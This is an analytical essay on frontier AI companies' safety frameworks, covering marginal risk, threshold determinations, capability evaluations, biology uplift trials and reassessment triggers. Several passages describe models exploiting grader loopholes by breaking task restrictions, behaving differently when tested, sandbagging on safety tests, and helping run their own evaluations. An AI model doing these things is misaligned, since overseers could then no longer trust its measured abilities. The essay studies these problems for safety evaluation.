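Safeguards matter in all these comparisons because a second model can add risk even if it is no more capable than the first. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards on each of two equally capable models. If the chances are independent, releasing the second model nearly doubles the attacker's chance of success, from 5% to almost 10%. If the first model's safeguards instead fail half the time, adding the better-protected model raises the chance only from 50% to 52.5%. The argument for releasing a similar model is therefore much stronger when the existing one is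 poorly protected.

### Ten releases of 10% each

A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large total increase in risk. If companies release ten models, and each one adds 10% to the risk posed by the best model already available, the tenth poses about 2.6 times the risk of the original baseline.

| Release | Risk compared with the previous best model | Risk compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
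| 1 | 10% higher | 1.10 times |
| 3 | 10% higher | 1.33 times |
| 5 | 10% higher | 1.61 times |
| 8 | 10% higher | 2.14 times |
| 10 | 10% higher | 2.59 times |

If each of ten releases raises risk by 10% over the one before, no single increase looks large, but the risk ends at about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰). The increases also grow because each is 10% of a larger amount. The first release adds 10% of the original risk, and the last adds about 24%.

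Now suppose a company requires new safeguards for any model that is at least 50% riskier than its baseline. The fifth release triggers the rule if the baseline is fixed at the start, but no release ever triggers it if the baseline moves to the best available model.

The moving comparison still has a use, because it shows how much of the final risk one company could have prevented alone. The fixed comparison shows only how much the risk has grown in total. If one of the ten companies had held back and the other nine had still made their improvements, the final risk would have been 2.36 times the starting risk instead of 2.59 times, or about 9% lower. If all ten had held back, they would have prevented 61% of the final risk.

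### The argument from rivals

The case for considering marginal risk begins with that 9%. If a model as capable as yours is already available with weaker safeguards, someone planning an attack will probably use that one instead. Withholding yours then does little for safety and deprives the people who would have used it for good.

Anthropic also describes a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This is Anthropic's main reason for separating what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

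Safeguards take computation and time. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models uses about 20% more computation, which a rival without such monitoring could use for something else. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning in August 2026 and put its largest training run on hold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a later company post, OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind.

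The pause shows that a leading company can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals, at least for a short time. It is weaker evidence about a pause of a year or more, where the argument is strongest. The claim about influence also depends on facts that are hard to check, such as whether a company needs one of the best models to do useful safety research, and whether the public would be worse off if a different company led. Each company has an interest in believing that it is more careful than its rivals.

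### When every company reasons this way

Every developer can use the marginal argument in turn, so risk can build up even when each developer's claim is accurate. In the ten-release example, each company could truthfully say that its model added only 10% to the risk, and that holding back would have lowered the final risk by only 9%. Yet the ten releases together would raise the risk to 2.6 times its starting level.

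The argument also treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. Anthropic's word "unavoidably" matters because some of the risk from other systems may be avoidable. If one company's release gives its competitors a reason to hurry, that company has helped cause the next increase in risk, but a marginal analysis attributes the increase to whoever makes the next release.

If a policy lets a company lower its safeguards because of what rivals are about to do, two companies could each lower theirs because they expect the other to. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces how Anthropic's earlier policies dealt with rivals. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor advancing so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version allowed it if any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's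 thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's policy is better in this respect because it requires the company to confirm what a rival has actually done.

Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and relied on the exception for rivals, it would have had an incentive to understate its marginal risk. They prefer its decision to drop the promise openly, but worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A milder version of the incentive remains, because Anthropic can avoid extra approval from the board and trust if it concludes that marginal risk played a role in a decision but not a major one.

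Anthropic's main reply is a promise to state absolute risk as well. In its Risk Reports, it must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it thinks the model adds little to the risk from everyone else. In the ten-release example, the tenth company would have to report the 2.59 along with its own 10%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August 2026 report's coverage of both kinds of risk. The extra requirements apply when Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify a release, and the report's coverage of marginal risk doesn't show that it did.

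A statement of absolute risk is useful only if the analysis behind it is sound. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's criticisms was that a staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. The promise also does not prevent a release. Williams and Freund expect that a company would attract less public attention by admitting unacceptable risk in a report and defending deployment than by pausing.

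Anthropic has also made two commitments under which comparison with competitors raises its standards, the reverse of a moving baseline's usual effect. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or loses its lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these commitments apply, and a competitor that keeps its progress secret could prevent either one from taking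 effect.

A rule that applied to every developer would address the problem more directly, since nobody could then justify weaker safeguards by pointing to an exempt rival. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which companies must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough. Williams and Freund respond that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared safety standards that would require developers to show they had adequate safeguards at each successive threshold before going further. They do not specify where the first threshold would be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

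## How test results become a finding that a threshold is crossed

At all three main companies, people examine the test results and decide whether a threshold has been crossed, rather than relying on a score alone. The companies differ mainly in what prompts a closer look and in what they do when the evidence is unclear.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI starts with automated tests. It calls them scalable evaluations because it now releases models too often to run a long study on each one. It runs these tests on every model its framework covers before deploying the model. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold.

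The testers try to match what a determined attacker could get out of the model. They use its most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, meaning software that gives a model tools and organises its work. If OpenAI planned to release the weights, the testers would also have to consider further training, since an attacker could then train the model too.

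Staff then put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive takes longer and can include experts trying to misuse the model, or a laboratory study by an outside organisation. It also lets OpenAI check whether the automated tests measure the right thing.

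The group reaches its finding by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so it can, for example, give less weight to a high score on a badly designed test. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may clear the model and recommend nothing more. If a score is above its indicative threshold, the group may still find either that the capability threshold has been crossed or that it hasn't.

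OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision, so that most of the models they flag are dangerous, and high recall, so that they flag most of the dangerous models. A lower indicative score improves recall, usually at the expense of precision. A flagged model only gets a closer look, while a missed one may get no further examination, so there is a good case for setting the scores low.

### Google's alert thresholds

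Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations. For each critical capability level (CCL), it also defines an alert threshold, which can draw on expert opinion as well as test scores. A model should reach the alert threshold early enough that it cannot pass the CCL before Google next assesses it. The gap between the alert threshold and the CCL is the safety buffer.

Suppose a score of 80 on some test corresponded to the CCL, models were gaining 5 points a month, and Google assessed them every four months. A model just below the alert threshold could gain 20 points before the next assessment, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 60. If progress doubled to 10 points a month, Google would have to lower the alert threshold to 40 or assess models every two months. Google provides for both responses when progress makes the buffer too small.

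The example assumes steady progress and a known score for the CCL, and real developers have neither. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a six-fold increase in scale. In an October 2024 self-review, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. It could not confidently predict with its methods how much a model would improve, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. The company thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

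When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still distant from the CCL, the plan may include "updating the alert threshold". Google doesn't say "raising", but that is the obvious change if a model has reached the threshold while still far from the CCL.

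Raising the alert threshold makes sense if the test turned out to be easier than expected, because an alert that every new model sets off is useless. But the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the alert was premature, which is a weakness in the framework. In the example above, raising the alert threshold from 60 to 70 would leave a buffer of only two months' progress, while assessments are four months apart. Google could reduce this problem by publishing each change with the evidence that the model was still far from the CCL.

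### Why one score does not settle the matter

Most of the tests are proxies, and it is often unclear what score would correspond to real danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an example from biology. The nonprofit SecureBio wrote questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. People with biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset of them, and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Anthropic expects that a model that did badly could not help with creative weapons work, but it does not know what score would show that a model could help.

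A score also depends on how evaluators elicit the model's capabilities. In one of Anthropic's AI research tests, the model must speed up a piece of low-level code. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold (the software around the model) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup. Changing the scaffold therefore moved the same model from just below the 8-hour level to above the 40-hour level.

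In the second version of its framework, OpenAI responds to this problem by treating any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, had criticised the first version and four other frameworks, partly because several of the five treated measured ability as actual ability. But OpenAI's advisory group can still clear a model because its scores are too low. That requires an upper bound, so the group would have to add a margin for what better elicitation might bring out. OpenAI says that it takes this uncertainty into account, but does not say how large a margin it leaves.

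Misuse tests have to be conservative because attackers may work much harder than a testing team to draw out a dangerous ability. Google says this problem is smaller for AI research, because it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. For its AI research thresholds, it can therefore also use what it knows about how much its own models are speeding up its work.

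Scores can also be misleadingly high. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, recent models had reached the top scores on two versions of the code-speeding task that restricted which methods they could use. Anthropic's scaffold kept prompting the model to consider whether it could do more, which often led it to break the restrictions in ways the automatic grader did not reject. The scores therefore reflected both skill and a tendency to ignore instructions, and Anthropic stopped relying on them.

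Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that both this and exploiting loopholes in tests have become more common, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. The worst case is sandbagging, in which a model does significantly worse on a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI says it would respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or by using a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored without it. Both responses require someone to suspect sandbagging first.

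A related problem is that models now help run the tests. Anthropic, working under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for evaluating that same model and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a model with bad aims could use such access to influence the measurement of its abilities. It did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, in which it had found no evidence of dangerous aims.

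### Ruling in and ruling out

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A rule-out test, like the biology question tests described earlier, can show that a model is probably below a threshold but not that it is above one. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model is above the threshold, so it is harder and requires consistent success. Even if a model passes a rule-in test, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it has crossed the threshold after considering all the evidence.

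The same test can be used to rule a threshold out or in. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out its lower biological threshold and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Scores in between called for more evidence. Opus 4.6's best scores in five attempts were 79% on one task and 90% on the other.

A hypothetical example shows why passing and failing a rule-out test are different kinds of evidence. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability before it is tested. Suppose also that a model with the ability passes the test 95% of the time, and a model without it passes half the time.

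| Chance that a model without the ability passes | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 32% |
| 90% | 11% | 21% |

In the first row, a fail nearly rules out the dangerous ability, while a pass raises the chance that the model has it from 20% to only 32%. The second row shows the same test after models in general have improved. Even those without the dangerous ability now usually pass, so testers call the test saturated. A pass then provides almost no information, and a fail is less reassuring than before.

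A developer may be unable to show either that a model has crossed a threshold or that it has not. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 for this reason. The evidence in the model's *System card* included trials of how much it helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, attempts by experts to misuse it, and tests of its virology knowledge. Together, these results did not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training.

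Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. In its February 2026 review of the policy, it wrote that this uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. A company can add safeguards to its own model because it is unsure, but it is much harder to persuade a competitor or a legislature to accept large costs on the same grounds.

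### Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

Anthropic had similar trouble with AI R&D-4, the AI research threshold in the policy then in force. A model reached it if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had written automated rule-out tests made up of short tasks from such a job, reasoning that a model that failed most of them could not do the whole job.

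In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. It scored 0.604 on one set of research tasks, just over the mark of 0.6, and solved 21 of 45 difficult software problems, just short of the half needed to pass. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below the threshold, because a researcher also has to work coherently for weeks, communicate with colleagues and judge what matters. The automated tests did not measure those abilities, so the company consulted its staff.

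Anthropic surveyed 18 technical employees, recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research. Anthropic had decided that the survey would support ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold if fewer than half of them thought it could completely automate a junior researcher, and if their median estimate of the productivity increase was below threefold. None of the 18 thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. The median estimate was that the model doubled productivity.

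For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees, this time including people who were not heavy users. It asked whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools would be more likely than not to turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely", partly because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. All five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so in the final count none of the 16 thought the model was, or would likely become, such a replacement within three months.

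| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the research tasks (mark: 0.6) | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Difficult software problems solved, out of 45 (mark: more than half) | 21 | 21.2 on average |
| Best speedup of low-level code | 252-fold | 427-fold |
| Staff surveyed | 18 | 16 |
| First said that replacement was likely or already possible | Not reported | 5 |
| Said so in the final count | 0 | 0 |
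| Median estimate of productivity gain | 100% | 100% |

The follow-up was reasonable, since people misread survey questions. But Anthropic describes contacting only the five who had said yes, so the check could lower the number of yes answers but not raise it. Some of the eleven who said no might also have had the wrong threshold in mind, perhaps a harder one. The second survey also had no pass mark set in advance. Anthropic said only that it would expect many positive answers about a model that had crossed the threshold.

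Other evidence supported the finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Employees reported that it lacked taste, had trouble revising its plans and lost track of large bodies of code. Anthropic also found that the model failed many real tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Still, the company said that ruling out the threshold was more tenuous than for any earlier model, and it expected that near-future models could cross it. Anthropic wrote on its policy page that ruling it out now needed judgements "more subjective than we would like".

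Anthropic reduced how much depended on whether a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. A model that crossed it would have needed ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks of misaligned behaviour to an acceptable level. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write such a case for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It published the case for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

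In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on course to give reliable answers for Opus 5. Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version focuses less on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk.

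### The evidence in biology

Biology has the longest record of developers moving from cheap tests to expensive ones. The cheap tests are now nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 scored 48% on the virology questions where human experts averaged 22%. It was also the first Claude model to pass the lower marks on all six computational biology tasks in a set. It met or nearly met the mark on every test for the lower biological threshold except one about evading the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. By then Anthropic considered its automated tests for the higher threshold largely saturated too. At the time, that threshold concerned substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources.

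Anthropic therefore relied on uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. In one, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological procedures. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would look for both a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded. Participants with Claude scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the expert graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to work.

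In the other trial, PhD-level experts tried to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained.

| Model used | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |

Opus 4.6 seems to have been less helpful than its predecessor, but the groups with more days made fewer mistakes, so the extra time could explain some or all of the differences between models. Anthropic also changed the pass mark. It had previously treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal, but now required an average below 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulty of carrying out a protocol in a real laboratory. None of the three models met either mark, so the change did not affect these results. But a future model whose users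 averaged three failures would count as a warning only under the old mark.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do in a laboratory, whereas the two trials above tested what people could write. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to have access to the internet without AI, and 77 to have access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants received safety training and practice with AI models, but no laboratory protocols. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

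Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

Only nine people finished, so the trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference. If AI had doubled the completion rate, about ten people would have finished with AI and five without, and the difference would not have been statistically significant in more than half of trials this size. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

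Other results in the trial suggest that AI gave some help. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% (P = 0.059). More of them also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range makes a very large effect unlikely but is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

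The trial also suggests why models that outscore experts on virology questions did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and novices struggled to get accurate answers from them. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the study, those with AI came to see AI as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

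The result is good evidence against treating a high benchmark score as proof of danger, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The trial used models from mid-2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was releasing Opus 4.6. Later models may make fewer mistakes with sequences, and later users may be better at working with the models.

### The 2026 findings

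Anthropic now calls its two thresholds CB-1, for known types of chemical and biological weapon, and CB-2, for novel ones. In July 2026 Anthropic said it treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1.

The higher threshold, CB-2, has become harder to rule out. *Claude Fable 5*, a system card that also covers the more capable Claude Mythos 5, called the finding that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That is consistent with the finding, because a model reaches CB-2 only if it can replace very rare specialists.

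*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence on the next version, agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2 but found the evidence thin. Most of the evidence came from experts who judged the model's advice. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the resources given to the model, so the test may have understated the model's ability. They were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of the biological and chemical findings, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks.

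In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed, but doubted that tests of this kind would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt applies to any system of buffers, because a buffer protects a developer only if the next model improves by about as much as expected. Correct findings about models that improved gradually are little evidence about a model that improves suddenly.

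### Pre-set marks or overall judgement

If a company sets a pass mark in advance and publishes it with the test and the score, outsiders can check whether the model passed. The company also has to choose the mark before it knows how much money depends on the result. But it still chooses the tests and how much effort to put into elicitation, and less effort gives a lower score. It can also change the mark between models, for good or bad reasons. Even a mark set in good faith soon becomes outdated at the current rate of progress. Anthropic found this with its AI research tests and is discontinuing most of them.

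Judgement copes with change better than fixed rules do, because a panel can discount a flawed test or consider evidence that nobody anticipated when the rules were written. A panel can also be more cautious than the scores require, as OpenAI was when it treated Astra as High in biology despite mixed scores. But outsiders usually see the conclusion and some of the evidence, not how the panel weighed it. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying a model, but it may summarise or redact them.

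The written policies do little to constrain this judgement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only the written policies, so a company could behave better or worse than its score. But if a company never defined "acceptable", an outsider cannot show that it misjudged whether a risk was acceptable when it made its finding.

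Collman and colleagues want companies to put probabilities, even rough ones, on their judgements. A company might report a 15% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. The number would be partly a guess, but outsiders could compare it with their own estimates and, over several models, see whether the company tended to be overconfident. At present a company can describe a rule-out as "less clear" for several models in a row without anyone knowing whether the company means a 5% or a 40% chance of being wrong.

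Pre-set marks and judgement work better together than alone. A company could set a rule-out mark in advance and use judgement to decide whether a model that exceeds it needs safeguards. The company would have to apply the safeguards or publish its reasons for thinking them unnecessary, and someone outside the company would check those reasons. The company could not avoid this by changing the mark after seeing the score.

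A company can instead take the required step whether or not the model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did for AI R&D-4. This was practical because the step was mainly a written report. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Few companies would stop development merely because they could not rule a threshold out, so the finding still matters a great deal when the required step is that disruptive.

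## When small improvements require a new assessment

Companies often release updates, smaller copies and new tools too quickly to give each one a full assessment. Incremental triggers set how much a model can change before a company has to assess it again. The first frameworks specified this amount numerically, while current ones mostly leave it to judgement.

### The first numerical triggers

All three main companies began by measuring change in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms so that models trained with different methods can be compared. Each paired this measure with a second trigger.

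| Developer and date | Rise in effective compute | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | Six months of accumulated improvements |

If effective compute rose 64-fold, these rules would prompt about six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google. OpenAI (2023) promised to test at least as often as its rule required, and more often if needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change", while Google was only "aiming" to test at its intervals.

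Anthropic worried that it might plan to stop training short of a threshold and discover too late that the model had passed it. Testing a half-trained model takes effort, and a serious evaluation can take a long time. The company therefore aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, larger than the fourfold interval between tests. A model that just misses the warning mark is slightly more than a sixfold increase away from the threshold. At the next test, after a fourfold increase, it would still need to increase by a factor of about 1.5 to reach the threshold. Training can continue within that margin while staff run the tests.

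Google's first framework left a smaller safety margin. Google designed its tests to give a warning at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, before a model reached a critical capability level. But it planned to test only once per sixfold increase, so a model that fell just short of the warning threshold in one round could be almost at the critical level by the next.

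### Estimating effective compute

A developer can estimate a model's effective compute by training a series of models with one method and increasing amounts of computation, then fitting a curve that predicts performance from computation. A new model's effective compute is the amount of computation at which the curve matches its performance. For example, a new model might use a better method and 3 units of computation, and perform as well as the old method would with 8 units. Its effective compute is then 8 units. If the last fully assessed model used the old method and 2 units, effective compute has risen by a factor of 4, although actual computation has risen by a factor of only 1.5.

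Anthropic first suggested measuring performance by cross-entropy loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In its later policy, Anthropic planned to use a weighted mixture of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. Because a mixture averages across subjects, a model that improved greatly in biology but barely in coding might stay under the fourfold mark. A full assessment would then depend on the Responsible Scaling Officer's discretion.

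A more serious weakness is that Anthropic's measure applied to the pretrained model, before the further training and tools that turn it into a product. By April 2025, OpenAI had written that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". Teaching a model to reason through long problems might greatly improve its abilities but would hardly change its effective compute. Giving it a web browser or better software for organising its work would not change effective compute at all.

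Anthropic's calendar trigger was meant to cover small improvements. The company counted them in months because it had no metric for their effect. This made the trigger easy to apply, but it did not account for the speed of progress. A measure of ability that doubles every year rises about 40% in six months, while one that doubles every three months quadruples.

Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger in October 2024 but dropped the sixfold buffer, which its methods could not establish with confidence. According to Anthropic's record of the change, staff would instead informally estimate how further training and research might improve a model's results on the same tests.

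### Compared with which model?

A numerical trigger also needs a reference point. Suppose a company requires a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The company fully assessed the model that preceded the first of these releases.

| Release | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the last full assessment | Full assessment under the second comparison? |
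|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | No |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | No |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | No |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times | Yes |
| 5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | No |

If the company compares each model with the previous release, it never has to do another full assessment, however capable its models become. If it instead compares each model with the last fully assessed model, the fourth release triggers the rule, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. That release then becomes the new reference point.

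The second comparison works only if the reference point stays the same between full assessments. A company might run a few quick tests on each release, find nothing alarming and make that release the new reference point. It would then be comparing each model with the previous release again, even though its policy referred to the last "assessed" model.

The fourth release is also well past the fourfold mark because the company in this example checks only finished releases. If each release is 1.5 times the previous one, a model could reach almost six times the reference point (just under 4 × 1.5) before the rule applied, which a sixfold buffer would barely cover. If each release is three times the previous one, the second would be at nine times the reference point. Anthropic's 2023 policy avoided this by requiring tests after each fourfold increase, even in the middle of a training run.

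A calendar trigger provides a backstop. If the company releases a model every two months, a six-month rule requires a full assessment at the third release, before the fourfold rule applies.

A company can also fix its reference point permanently. Anthropic did this when it promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. Small improvements eventually add up to enough to trigger a rule like this, but once models are well beyond the reference point, every new frontier model triggers it. That would be hard to sustain if each release needed months of laboratory trials.

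### The current triggers

None of the three companies' current frameworks sets the threshold for a new assessment as a multiple of effective compute. Each describes the kind of change that matters and leaves the company to judge whether it has occurred.

| Developer | What prompts a new assessment or analysis | What the model is compared with | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public deployment of a "significantly more capable" model | All models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed | Anthropic; its Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy |
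| Google DeepMind | New or greater abilities that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | The last version to have a critical capability assessment | Google, without naming a particular person or committee |
| OpenAI | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses | The threshold and existing reports; for some derived models, the original model | The Safety Advisory Group, in ambiguous cases |

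Anthropic's current rule requires the company to publish an analysis of the new model's risks. The previous rule required a comprehensive assessment, which included mapping threats, running tests, drawing out the model's abilities and forecasting further improvement. The current rule also covers models used only by Anthropic's staff. If the company determines that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

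A new model requires a new assessment only if it is significantly better than every model Anthropic has publicly analysed. This avoids repeating work for models weaker than an existing one. But an analysis in a system card counts, and Anthropic publishes a system card with every release. In a series of small improvements, each model could therefore become part of the reference point for the next. Anthropic would still have published something about each model, but each analysis might be brief and rely on the one before.

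Anthropic's Risk Reports limit this problem. The company publishes one every three to six months. Each covers all the models it has publicly deployed as of a cutoff date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. At the longest permitted interval, a model released just after the cutoff might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, although Anthropic would publish its system card at release.

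**Google DeepMind.** Google runs a full critical capability assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google also believes that the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

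Google applies the first part through what it calls a material capability change assessment, usually after a round of post-training (training that follows a model's initial, general training). Staff look at the version's origin, size, performance on general benchmarks, and modality (the kinds of data it handles, such as text or images). For the second part, they may run lighter versions of the early warning tests to confirm the model is still below the threshold.

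The second part saves Google from repeating biology trials just because a model has become better at translation. But Google's example of a gain that matters is a version reaching a critical level that its predecessor had not reached, and the full assessment is meant to find that out. Staff must therefore use lighter tests to judge whether the full assessment might give a different answer. If the lighter tests are poor, the company may never run the assessment that would expose the mistake.

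Google considers two versions the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Reasoning and tool use can improve a great deal without a new run, so a much more capable version may still count as an update, which needs a full assessment only if it meets both parts of the test.

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release externally. It also covers incremental updates and distilled models, which are usually smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". In a footnote, OpenAI adds that if it has found a model to be below the High threshold, versions it makes by distilling, fine-tuning or compressing that model ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to think that capability has increased significantly.

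This is a sensible default, because a compressed copy is usually no more capable than the original. The word "unexpectedly" is less helpful, because five updates could each improve a model by about as much as staff expected and together take it over a threshold. OpenAI's more general rule, which applies to any update with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, would cover the fifth, but someone has to notice that the total has become large. OpenAI would rely less on this if it recorded how far each updated model was from the last one it fully tested.

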